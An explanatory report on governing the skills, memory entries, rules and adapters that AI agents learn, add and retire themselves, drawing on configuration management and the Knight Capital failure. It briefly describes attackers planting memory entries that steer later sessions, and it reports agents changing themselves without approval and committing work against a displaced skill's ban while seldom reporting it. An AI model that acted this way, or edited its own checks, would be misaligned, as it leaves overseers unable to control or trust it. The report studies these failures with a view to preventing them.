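# Governing the components that an AI system learns, adds and removes by itself

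## What learned components are and how an AI comes to add and remove them

A large language model gets most of its abilities from training, during which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers called weights. After release, the developer normally leaves the weights alone, so each new conversation starts from the same state. Many products now place this fixed, or frozen, model inside an agent, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also given agents a place to keep what they worked out on one task for use on the next. Separate pieces accumulate there, such as a file containing a procedure or a one-line note about a user's habits.

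A learned component is a separable part of an AI system, learned from the system's own experience, that a person or the system itself can add or remove without retraining the rest. The base model's weights don't qualify, because nobody can cleanly remove a single lesson from them. A web-search tool is easy to remove, but it doesn't qualify either, because a developer wrote it.

### Skills, memory entries, rules and adapters

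A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI lab Nous Research, keeps each skill as a folder on the user's disk. Nous Research's *Skills System* includes an example of a skill that the agent itself wrote for deploying software to a cluster of servers. Each folder's main file explains when to use the skill, lists the steps in order and the known pitfalls, and gives a way to check the result. At first the model receives only a list of skill names and short descriptions, totaling about 3,000 tokens (word fragments). It opens a skill's full text when the description fits the task.

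*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for agents, formally defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a function that takes the agent's observations and goal and returns yes or no. The agent needs it to tell when the skill applies. The policy π maps observations and history to the next action or to a call to another skill. T determines when the skill has finished, and therefore when a procedure that called it can resume. R is the interface: a name, parameters and return values.

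A memory entry is a fact, preference or lesson that the system stores and places in the model's input in later sessions. GitHub (2026) describes an example from its coding assistant, Copilot. While reviewing a change, Copilot finds the same version number in three files. It stores the fact that the numbers must match, the reason, and the files' locations. GitHub keeps the entry with the project's repository (its shared store of code). When an agent next starts work there, the software adds the most recent entries to the prompt.

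A rule is a stored condition and the action or restriction that applies when it holds. Bugbot, a program from the software company Cursor, looks for errors in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and derives rules from how developers respond to its comments. One rule might be "When a change touches only test files, do not comment on speed." Users can see and edit the rules in a dashboard, and Bugbot receives the active ones as extra instructions at each review. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, counted more than 44,000 learned rules from more than 110,000 repositories with the feature switched on.

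An adapter, usually a low-rank one (LoRA), is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen base model. A company might train one on the support conversations that its agent handled well. The server stores the adapter as a file beside the base model, and the serving software includes its weights in the model's calculations, so nothing appears in the prompt. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey that counts adapters as a type of skill, compares the types by what a maintainer can do with them. According to the survey, a maintainer cannot revise a pure adapter without retraining it, move it to a different base model or read it as text, and can check it only by running the model and observing its behavior.

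Text components are easier to remove. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) acknowledges that skills and rules in the prompt can generalise to new tasks, but notes that this ability still depends on the external text. Removing the file therefore stops its direct effect.

The kinds of text component overlap. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places them on a single axis according to how much the system has condensed its experience, from raw records through remembered episodes and skills to rules. GitHub's version-number entry is worded as a fact but works as a rule that whoever changes one file must change the other two. Classifying components by where they are stored and how they load is most useful for finding and removing them. When deciding whether to admit a component, what it makes the agent do matters more than its label.

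### Who decides

Sometimes a person installs a component, much as they would install any other software. When a Hermes user picks a skill from a public catalogue, the desktop program shows the skill's source and destination and asks for confirmation, and a security scanner checks the files.

Sometimes the system proposes a change and a person decides whether to approve it. Hermes has a setting, `write_approval`, that holds every new skill, edit or deletion until the user accepts or rejects it.

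That setting is off by default. Hermes then writes skills without asking, both during a conversation and in a background review that runs roughly every ten turns, according to Nous Research's *Curator*. One line in a configuration file therefore determines whether the agent asks before changing itself. The subject here is changes made without asking, including removals. A background program in Hermes takes long-unused skills out of service, and Bugbot automatically disables rules that stop being useful, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*.

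The same background review can also patch skills that a person wrote or downloaded. The patched file is then partly a learned component, but a control that covers only files the agent created would miss it.

### From growing networks to the products of 2026

The idea of adding a part for each task is older than language models. In 2016 Andrei Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind described progressive neural networks, which gained a new column of layers for every new task. The earlier columns stayed frozen, so the network kept its old abilities. But the network grew with each task, and a researcher decided when to add a column.

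Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, left that decision to the agent. It played the video game Minecraft by having a language model write small programs. According to Jiang and colleagues, one part of Voyager proposed increasingly difficult tasks, and when the agent succeeded at a new one, the solution became a candidate for a library of skills that the agent could use in later tasks. The model's weights never changed. According to a comparison in *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Voyager had no rule for discarding skills that did badly and no limit on the number in use. The paper's own system, also called Ratchet, has a frozen model write, select and retire its own skills for programming problems.

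By 2026 the practice had reached ordinary products, three of which illustrate most of the questions that follow.

Hermes Agent, which Nous Research publishes under the open MIT licence, runs on the user's own machine or server. It saves procedures as skill files and keeps small lasting facts in a separate memory. Its maintenance program, the curator, tracks how often the agent uses each skill and moves neglected ones to an archive.

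GitHub Copilot Memory stores facts about a repository and preferences of individual users, and several Copilot agents share them. Before using a repository fact, an agent checks the lines of code cited for it. In a controlled comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it used memory and 83% when it did not. In March 2026, GitHub announced that individual subscribers would have the feature unless they turned it off (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*).

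Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that its memory stores are collections of text documents that the agent reads and edits like files, and that every change saves an uneditable version of the document. A function called "dreaming", in research preview since May 2026, reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), updates can be automatic or reviewed beforehand. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, adds that the job never alters the original store, and that the developer attaches the new one to later sessions or discards it. Automatic updating presumably means that the developer's program attaches the new store without anyone reading it.

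### The states of a component

A component's life can be described in five states. A *candidate* is in storage but has no effect yet. A component on *trial* runs under observation, either on a limited set of tasks or alongside normal work without influencing it. Admission is the decision to let a component into use, which makes it *active*. The active set is all the components that the running system can load at a given moment. Retirement removes a component from the active set but keeps a copy, and the component is then *retired*. It becomes *deleted* when the stored copy is destroyed.

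The arrows mostly run forward, and a candidate or trial component that fails goes straight to retired or deleted. One arrow runs back, from retired to active, which is why retirement and deletion are kept separate. A mistaken retirement reduces performance somewhat until someone reverses it, but the system has to relearn a deleted component. An edit fits the same scheme if the new text is treated as a new candidate and the old text retires once its replacement is admitted.

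Existing systems implement only parts of this.

| State | Hermes Agent | Copilot Memory | Bugbot | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Only with write approval on | None | Candidate rule | Candidate skill |
| Trial | None | None | Evaluation on incoming pull requests | Use on training tasks early in a run |
| Active | Active, then "stale" | Stored entry | Active rule | Active skill |
| Retired | Archived | None | Disabled | Deprecated |
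| Deleted | By a purge command, or by the agent during a session | After 28 days without use, or by hand | By a user | Never |

Unlike the other systems, GitHub's Copilot Memory deletes an unused entry after 28 days without archiving it first. This is tolerable for facts that an agent can rediscover in the code, but less so for a preference the user stated once. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget something only downvotes the entry, and the user has to go to the settings page to delete it permanently.

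### Why a release process does not cover these changes

Companies already have a procedure for changing an AI product. Zhao describes how Cursor improved Bugbot before it had learned rules. The team altered the program, tested offline whether developers fixed a larger share of the reported bugs, and shipped the change if they did. The share rose from 52% in July 2025 to nearly 80%, so the procedure evidently worked. It requires a fixed version that testers can examine before anyone uses it.

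An agent that edits itself provides no such version. In a Ratchet run of 100 rounds over about six and a half hours, the system wrote some 152 skills and retired 89, or about one change every 100 seconds. A product in daily use will change more slowly, but Hermes can still rewrite a skill several times in a working day while its version number stays the same. The changes also differ between deployments. Bugbot's rules belong to particular repositories, and no central test can reproduce the rules of 110,000 repositories.

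The problem gets worse when components are combined, because fifty skills, each present or absent, allow 2^50 active sets, or about a million billion. Ratchet avoids most of this problem by loading at most one skill per task, but an agent that puts many memory entries into one prompt still has it.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that people usually reason about an agent's safety one episode at a time, concluding that the agent behaves well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That argument fails once stored text can steer later sessions. An attacker can plant an entry in one session, and it may take effect weeks later, when every prompt that anyone inspects looks harmless.

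A developer could test the learning mechanism before release instead of the individual components. Such testing is necessary, but it doesn't show whether a particular component learned later is any good. GitHub did something like this with Copilot. Its engineers planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines, and in every test case the agents found the contradiction and corrected the entry. This is good evidence that the citation check works, but the planted errors were of the kind it is designed to catch. User preferences have no code to check against, so Copilot relies on the model's judgement for those.

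Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark from early 2026, in which skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. Ratchet reports the second figure as zero, but on either figure self-written skills brought no benefit by default.

### What the surveys found about maintenance

Research on the subject is very new. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, 103 date from 2026. Li divides the life of a skill library into eight stages, including verification, maintenance and governance. The survey concludes that many libraries are still static, "authored once, versioned rarely", and have little connection to the records needed to tell whether a skill is still useful.

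Jiang and colleagues, whose search for agent systems ended in February 2025, use seven stages and include retirement in the last one, evaluation and update. Their table of 19 representative systems shows that earlier work was lopsided. Storage is a primary focus in ten systems, but evaluation and update is also a primary focus in only one of those ten, a game-playing agent called CRADLE.

The *Experience Compression Spectrum* review covered more than twenty systems and found lifecycle management, meaning versioning, conflict detection and deprecation, "largely neglected". The same seven researchers then built Ratchet and compared it with 13 earlier systems. By their account, four of the 13 partly supported retiring components based on measured results, and none fully supported it. They call the slow decline of an untended collection "library drift". Their comparison deserves some caution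 because they were judging rivals against their own design, but Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern across 435 works, where research concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

These surveys mostly describe research papers, but products are ahead of the papers on versioning and retirement. Hermes has an archive and a log of skill changes, and Claude's memory stores keep past versions. Conflict detection is less settled. *Ratchet* filters out near-duplicate skills but not contradictory ones. *LatticeMind* (2026), a memory design for groups of agents, marks each item as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded, so that a disagreement stays visible until something resolves it. GitHub considered a separate service to resolve conflicts between stored memories in advance, but decided against it because of the engineering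 complexity and the cost of model calls. Copilot's agents check a memory for contradictions only when they are about to use it, and they compare it with the code, not with other memories.

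## What software configuration management offers

Engineers who make cars, medicines and computer systems have long worked on products whose parts keep changing. They use configuration management to track which version of each part a product contains, who approved it, and whether the product in use matches the records. ISO (2017), the international standards body, gives general guidance in ISO 10007. The engineering association IEEE (2012) wrote a standard for systems and software, IEEE 828, and withdrew it in March 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-128 for federal agencies, titled *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), which defines a configuration item as an identifiable part of a system that an organization controls as a unit.

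The organization decides how large an item is. One office may treat all its laptops as a single item while another tracks each machine. The same choice applies to an agent's memory. A store of a thousand entries could be one item, which is easy to version, but then approving or removing a single entry requires a new version of the whole store. For a skill, the natural item is the whole folder, because a script next to the main file can change what the skill does.

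### The four functions

IEEE's standard has separate processes for identification, change control, status accounting and auditing, and ISO lists the same four after a planning step. Johnson and colleagues divide the work into phases but include largely the same activities.

Identification means choosing the items and giving each version a label that never refers to anything else.

Change control is the process that takes a change from request to completion. In the NIST guide, someone requests the change and records the request, then staff decide whether it needs control, analyze its effect on security, test it, approve it, install it, verify the installation and close the request. At least one authorized person other than the requester must vet the change. An agent that writes its own skills without asking, as Hermes does by default, requests, approves and installs its own changes. Johnson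 and colleagues add that the process needs access restrictions, because without them people can make changes outside it. For an agent, that means its ordinary file-editing tool must not be able to write to the folder it loads skills from.

Status accounting formally records the current configuration, proposed changes, and the progress of approved changes. It records approval and installation separately, and a system can have problems when a change has been approved but not installed, or installed but not approved.

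An audit compares the running system with the approved record, and also looks for parts that the record doesn't mention.

| Function | Skill | Rule | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The whole folder, including scripts | Condition, action, and the users or repositories it covers | Weights file and the exact base model it fits |
| Change control | Test on tasks; read the scripts and the permissions they need | Check what the rule suppresses as well as what it triggers | Run the model with and without it, since nobody can read the weights |
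| Status accounting | Which agents can load this version | Where the rule applies, and since when | Which servers have it in memory |
| Audit | Compare the files, then the list that the model receives | Compare the actual prompt with the approved rules | Compare the loaded file, then rerun fixed test tasks |

Checking the files is not enough for skills, because a skill can be in its folder while its description is missing from the list that the model receives. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which caps the length of this list. They raised the cap for their experiment. With the normal cap, 95.8% of the lists for the largest model in one set-up would have lost at least one of the two descriptions under study.

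Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, applies the four functions to agents and supplies working software. Under this design, events at runtime may add information to the records but may not directly modify the controlled configuration. A skill that an agent writes during a task is therefore only a candidate until a person or a separate program admits it. Quessadda-Vial evaluated how well the scheme represents systems built with three agent frameworks and traces the impact of changes in them, so it is still unknown whether it prevents failures in use.

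### Name, content and behavior

People and other components refer to a component by its name, such as `deploy-cluster`, which normally stays the same when the component is edited. Its content hash is a short string computed from the bytes of its file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Quessadda-Vial stores an identifier for the item, an identifier for each unchangeable revision, and the hash.

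None of these records the component's behavior, meaning what the system does when it has the component. That needs measurement. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, give an exact definition of a skill's effect. Their skills determine where a model zooms in on a screenshot before it clicks. For task i, let D_i be 1 if model m clicks correctly without the skill and 0 if it doesn't, and let F_i be the same score with skill s. The effect is then

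τ_m(s) = E[F_i − D_i],

the average difference over a given set of tasks. The subscript m matters because the same skill can have a different effect on every model. In an agent that loads several components, the effect also depends on which others are present. Two versions of a skill can therefore behave alike only on a stated model, with stated companions and tasks, and within a stated margin.

The choice of score also matters, because two skills can look interchangeable if evaluators measure only completed tasks. Yan and colleagues tested pairs of skills that do the same job and found that agents completed about as many tasks with the first skill (57.2%) as with the second (58.1%). They also checked specific requirements in the first skill's text that a competent model would not meet unprompted, such as a ban on committing code. Agents met 57.3% of these requirements with the first skill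 and 46.3% with the second.

When someone rewords a skill without changing its meaning, the name stays the same, the hash changes, and the behavior may change. The model picks a skill by its name and description, so a new description can change how often the skill runs even if the instructions are identical. The nearest measurement concerns a rename. When Yan and colleagues put one extra character in front of a competing skill's name, use of the original skill rose by 4.4 percentage points, a small shift, but one caused by a meaningless edit. The reworded skill should count as a new revision of the same item, and it should not inherit the old revision's test results. If the description changed, the new test must cover which skill the agent picks.

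Conversely, a skill can keep the same name and hash but behave differently under a new base model. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports that the same skill for spreadsheet tasks, given to six models, raised one model's score by 1.8 points and another's by 9.5. A different skill, drawn from a weaker model's experience, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. More reassuringly, skills that Claude Opus 4.6 developed in *CoEvoSkills* (2026) raised the pass rates of six other models by roughly 35 to 44 points. Both findings fit the explanation in *WikiSkill* (2026) that general procedures carry over between models, whereas a workaround for one model's weakness can harm another.

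Zhang and colleagues give some reason not to run a full retest after every change of model. They moved five skills from Claude Haiku to Sonnet and from Sonnet to Opus. Effects shifted by up to 6.9 points on held-out tasks, but no skill detectably switched between helpful and harmful. On one benchmark, a full retest on 96 tasks reversed five of eight decisions about whether to keep a skill. The estimated effect behind each reversal was no larger than a single task, and only two of the five reversals agreed with the held-out results. A small retest can therefore do worse than keeping the old decision. Both moves were to a larger model from the same company, and the researchers did not test a downgrade or a change of provider, where the risk is presumably greater. After a model change, the maintainer should keep the skill's revision number, mark its test results as belonging to the old model,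 and overturn the old decision only on clear evidence.

A skill made by merging two others needs a new name and its own tests, because it can behave differently from the two originals used together. In *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), a model with two commit-message skills in its prompt followed the second skill's format in full and ignored the first, even the rules that conflicted with nothing. When the researchers merged the pair into one skill, the model followed both. The merged skill's record should list both originals as parents, so that anyone who later has to remove one parent's influence can find the merged text.

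### Why the baseline covers the whole system

Johnson and colleagues define a baseline as a set of specifications that reviewers have agreed on at a point in time and that can be altered only through change control. Quessadda-Vial requires a baseline to list exact revisions. An entry would have to name "revision 14 of the deploy skill", for example, because the content of "the deploy skill" could change the next day.

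The evidence is against treating a collection of skills as approved because each skill was approved separately. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes skills trained into a model's weights, so it is most relevant to adapters. Of 72 trained skills for handling digits, 70 would have passed an individual admission test, but every ordered pair interfered when the model had to apply both in a single call. The paper states that this result motivates tests for text skills but does not predict their outcome. For text skills, Yan and colleagues found that installing a second skill for the same job cut use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, while installing an unrelated skill cut it by 5.9.

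The running system can be written as b = (m, C, h), where m is the exact base model, C is the set of component revisions, and h is everything around them: the agent software, its settings and its fixed instructions. A test result applies to a particular b, so after a change to m or C, the old result describes a system that is no longer running. The folder that holds a skill is also part of h, because Claude Code lets a user's personal skill override a project's skill of the same name. The cap on the skill list is part of h too.

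A company that rents a model over the internet never receives the weights, so it cannot compute a hash of m and has to rely on the provider's version label. Zhang and colleagues logged the label that the service returned with every request, which would reveal a substitution only if the provider changed the label.

Recording b after every change takes little work, because the record needs only a list of identifiers and hashes, but testing and approving b takes a lot. An agent that edits itself many times a day will therefore produce many recorded states and few baselines. Existing tools for running agents don't yet make baselines easy to create. Quessadda-Vial compared five such platforms and found that all of them version prompts but none provides an unchangeable baseline of the whole configuration.

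### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a faulty software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings and paid $12 million to settle (SEC, 2013).

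Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

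In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a stock exchange program for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

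When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and some 4 million trades. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

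While the system kept trading, staff looked for the fault and uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and the flagged orders now started it there.

Power Peg had been unused for nine years but could still be called, so disuse alone does not retire a component. The same problem occurs with skills. When a personal skill overrides a project skill in Claude Code, the project skill disappears from the list the model sees, but its files stay on disk. Yan and colleagues found that models still read those files in 29.2% of runs, and the largest model did so in 53.1%. Moving files to an archive folder that the agent can open is therefore a weak form of retirement. They have to go somewhere the agent has no permission to read.

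The reused flag is a reason never to give a new component a retired one's name. If a memory entry contains the instruction "use `deploy` for production", the system will send work to whatever component currently has that name. Power Peg also broke while it was out of use, because Knight changed the code around it. An archived skill can break the same way when a colleague changes the software it calls, so it needs to be tested again before anyone restores it.

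A rollback should restore a whole recorded baseline, including whatever feeds the restored parts. Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers but kept accepting orders that used the flag's new meaning. This left old code running on new inputs, a combination that Knight had never approved and that was different from the previous week's system. Similarly, if `deploy` goes back to an older version, the memory entries written for the newer version have to be rolled back too. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses before anyone had found the cause.

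### Where learned components differ from software

The Knight failure was easy to explain afterwards because the flag called the code, and an engineer could have found that link by searching the program. Learned components often have no such link. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., Google, 2015) explains that changing one input signal to a trained model can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also warns of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

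Ordinary software packages usually declare what they need and what they conflict with, so an installer can refuse a bad combination before anything runs. Skills declare very little, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) still lists a standard format with dependency and version fields as future work. The model resolves conflicts itself, during the task. In one of Yan and colleagues' runs, a project skill called `checkpoint` banned any change to the project's version history. After the researchers added a similar skill, `checkpoint-2`, the agent used that one instead and committed the work. It finished the task without mentioning which skill it had used. The agent's final reply named the skill it had used in 0.9% of the 113 runs where the second skill displaced the first. Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four installed skills in public repositories sits beside another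 that does the same job.

A team can declare some dependencies itself. Yan and colleagues wrote a small program that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the competing skill and pointed it to the intended one. The agent switched in 96% of cases and met the intended skill's distinctive requirements about as often as when it had chosen that skill unaided. But someone has to know beforehand that the two skills compete. *When Skills Fail to Compose* suggests testing ordered pairs and running untested ones in separate calls. Fifty skills make 2,450 ordered pairs, and testing them all would still miss effects that arise only when three skills are combined.

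The same system can also give different outputs for the same input. When Yan and colleagues repeated runs with nothing changed, the repeats agreed in 88.9% of comparisons on whether the agent used the installed skill. At that rate, a test that required an exact match on ten independent tasks would fail an unchanged system about 69% of the time. Software teams often treat any difference from the expected output as an error, but for an agent they have to compare success rates over many runs. Restoring a baseline brings back its files but does not guarantee the same answers.

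Speed is the most obvious mismatch. The usual authority in configuration management is a change board, typically two or more people who review each proposal. At five minutes per change, a board would have needed about 20 hours to review the 241 changes that Ratchet made in six and a half hours.

### Approving classes of change

Johnson and colleagues already let an organization define types of change that can go ahead without individual review, because they are exempt or approved in advance. Staff note the type on the request, make the change and update the records. In an emergency, they may make the change first and have the board review it as soon as practical. Medical-device regulators and EU law also have forms of advance approval.

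A board could approve a class of changes to learned components once and leave each change in that class to automated tests. Reasonable candidates include adding memory entries that cite a line of code a program can check, and archiving unused skills. A new script, a wider permission or the removal of a restriction should still go to a person. The agent must not be able to edit the tests or decide which class its own change falls into. Johnson and colleagues similarly advise that testing tools for conventional systems should be under configuration control.

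This solves much of the problem of speed, but the tests only detect problems that somebody thought to measure. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adding a competing skill did not reduce the share of tasks completed, but it did cause the loss of the first skill's safety rules. A test that measured only completion would have approved the new skill automatically. The process also misses changes that a provider makes to the base model without notice, because nobody files a request for them. Running fixed test tasks on a schedule, even when no component is known to have changed, might reveal these changes.

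Approval by class also applies to each change separately. A hundred memory entries may each be harmless but together push an agent toward a habit that no reviewer would have accepted. A team can limit this by capping the number of automatic changes allowed after each baseline. When the agent reaches the cap, it stops admitting new components until a person has reviewed the accumulated result.

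## Creating a component: the evidence needed before it enters use

A language model can draft a candidate skill in minutes. Control depends on admission, the separate decision to let the system use the draft. Hermes skips this step by default.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a well-written draft is little proof that a component works. It contains 87 tasks from fields such as natural science, finance and software, each with skills prepared by experts and a program that checks the result. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, with and without the skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

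In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. Pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. (The 1.3-point loss that Jiang and colleagues cite comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.) The researchers traced the losses to skills that the agent never found when it needed them, effort spent on writing instead of solving, and content that was confidently stated but wrong. These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the result isn't evidence against skills drawn from experience. It does mean that a maintainer can't infer a skill's usefulness from the quality of its prose or the strength of the model that wrote it.

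### From trigger to full admission

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) gives the example of a retail assistant that recommends changing an order before checking whether the order is eligible. The software reports no error, so ordinary monitoring misses the mistake. Suppose this assistant can write skills, and its candidate skill is a short procedure for checking eligibility first. A careful system would take the candidate through six steps.

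The process needs a trigger, which in Hermes is a schedule. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system that automates work on websites and considers a new workflow only when enough similar runs have accumulated. Under that rule, one bad conversation about an ineligible order would not produce a skill. However, the system also learns slowly from rare but serious mistakes.

In the next step, drafting, the model needs to read the runs that prompted the change but must not see the tasks that will later test the result. Li and colleagues reject any skill containing file names, unexplained numbers or expected outputs from a particular task, because such a skill would give away the answers. The same automatic check would work on an agent's own drafts.

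The system then looks for duplicates. Yan and colleagues found that a second skill for the same job can draw use away from the first. Comparing names won't catch duplicates that have different names, and searching by content is better but imperfect. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested search over 79,141 skills, and their best model found every skill a query needed in only 62.7% of cases. A duplicate check on a library of that size would presumably miss some overlaps too.

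The next step is a test on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that were not used to draft the candidate. The agent attempts each task with and without the candidate. For the retail assistant, the tasks should include both eligible and ineligible orders, because a skill that makes the agent refuse every change would do very well on the ineligible ones.

A candidate that passes then enters a trial, where it handles real requests and runs alongside the other components that real users have. A fixed test set reproduces neither condition well. The trial also exposes users to the candidate's mistakes, so it should start with few users and reversible actions. A short trial provides little evidence. By the Wilson bound, a standard formula for small samples, five uses without a failure are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate as high as 35%, and fifty with a rate of about 5%. El Hattami and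 colleagues use the same bound to stop their system from treating a group of cases as safe merely because the group is small.

Full admission lifts the limits of the trial. It covers only the exact revision that went through the earlier steps.

In *SkillWiki*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a repository with a similar sequence of candidate, draft, verified and released states. The repository presents each change as a comparison with the previous version. Software agents review the changes by default, though a user can overrule them at any point. In the evaluation, 125 documents, scripts and other sources yielded 99 candidates, all of which entered the governed repository. This shows that the system runs, but not whether the reviewers would stop a bad skill.

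### SELM's validation gate

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a gate simple enough to state in one line. Their system divides the available tasks into a training set, a selection set and a final test set. The agent works through a batch of training tasks with its current library, L. A second model reads the runs and proposes up to five new skills and three edits, which produce a candidate library, L′. The agent then attempts the selection set, D, with the candidate library, and the system computes

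V(L′) = (1/|D|) Σ r(L′, x),

the average score r over all tasks x in D. It keeps L′ only if V(L′) is higher than V(L).

To measure the gate's effect, the researchers removed it and reran the system on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.5%. The same model scored 44.3% with no skills, so learning without the gate was slightly worse than not learning at all. The drop is large, but it comes from one benchmark and one model, and removing two other parts of the system together, both of which consolidate lessons over longer periods, lowered accuracy almost as much.

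One run reported in the paper appears to conflict with the rule. With a smaller model, the library grew from five skills to ten in the first round while accuracy on the selection set stayed at 17.5%. A gate that requires improvement should have rejected the change. The score can include partial credit, so it may have risen even though the number of fully solved tasks did not. If it did not rise, the gate admitted five skills that had shown no benefit.

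The gate also evaluates the whole batch at once, so one very useful new skill can allow four mildly harmful ones to pass. Evaluating the whole library is otherwise useful because it tests the components together, but it doesn't show which of them are responsible for an improvement.

### Credit attribution in SkillsVote

After a run, SkillsVote, a system by Liu and colleagues, divides the record into subtasks, each with a single objective, one main source of evidence about success and at most one associated skill. For each subtask, the system records whether the outcome can be known from the environment (for example, a test program passed), from a person's judgment, or not at all. It then assigns responsibility for the outcome to the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the result signal. Finally, it extracts anything reusable that the agent discovered.

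Suppose the retail assistant attempts an order change with a "change order" skill loaded. If the change succeeds but the assistant ignored the skill and found the eligibility check by itself, the skill should get no credit. A failure because the order system was down is likewise no reason to rewrite the skill.

The system then considers updating the library only when a subtask succeeds and produces a reusable discovery. It merges discoveries that support the same lesson into one proposal. It edits an existing skill if that skill shaped the work and the discovery extends it, creates a new skill if the discovery stands alone, and makes no change if the evidence is weak.

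SELM, by contrast, also writes skills from repeated failures. A failure doesn't show what would have worked, so a lesson drawn from it is partly a guess. This is acceptable because SELM tests the resulting skill afterwards. SkillsVote is stricter about where a lesson comes from, but none of its three criteria requires running the finished skill.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with three models on two sets of programming and command-line tasks. Learning during the tests raised scores in all six combinations of model and task set, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. A simpler method that turned completed runs into skills without attribution lowered scores in three of the six. Each gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, and GPT-5.2 lost 6.7 points on the hardest command-line tasks. The rise in all six combinations is better evidence than any single figure, and it suggests that attribution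 mainly prevents harm.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft offers a commercial version of this process in Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. Komma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning agent skills from production traces*, start from the trace of each run, which contains the request, reasoning, tool calls and answer. An agent's repeated mistakes usually show in its traces, but Komma, Kim and colleagues describe the work of turning traces into a fix as slow and manual. Foundry's optimizer does much of the drafting. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Foundry links traces, experts' annotations and evaluations to the optimizer, which proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. The optimizer was still in preview in November 2026.

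Ranking proposals is not enough to decide whether to admit one, because the best may still be worse than the current version. Microsoft (2026) places the control at a later stage, in regression tests, which check that what used to work still works, and in a CI/CD pipeline, which automatically tests and releases updates. A team can set such a pipeline to wait for a named person or to release whatever passes, so who approves a learned skill presumably depends on how each customer configures its pipeline. Teams should also avoid admitting a new skill and a new model in the same proposal, because they could not tell from a better score which one helped.

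### An edit is a new version

Most systems have looser checks for changing a skill than for adding one. The evidence suggests that changes need the stricter checks, at least for skills that experts wrote.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, gave six models expert skills and told them to identify problems and improve the text. The models saw no tasks, results or judgments. Over thirty rounds, each rewrite replaced the previous one, and the same model then used the result. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate had fallen by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Every model lost at least 10 points by the end. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy after thirty rounds was 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models reached with no skill.

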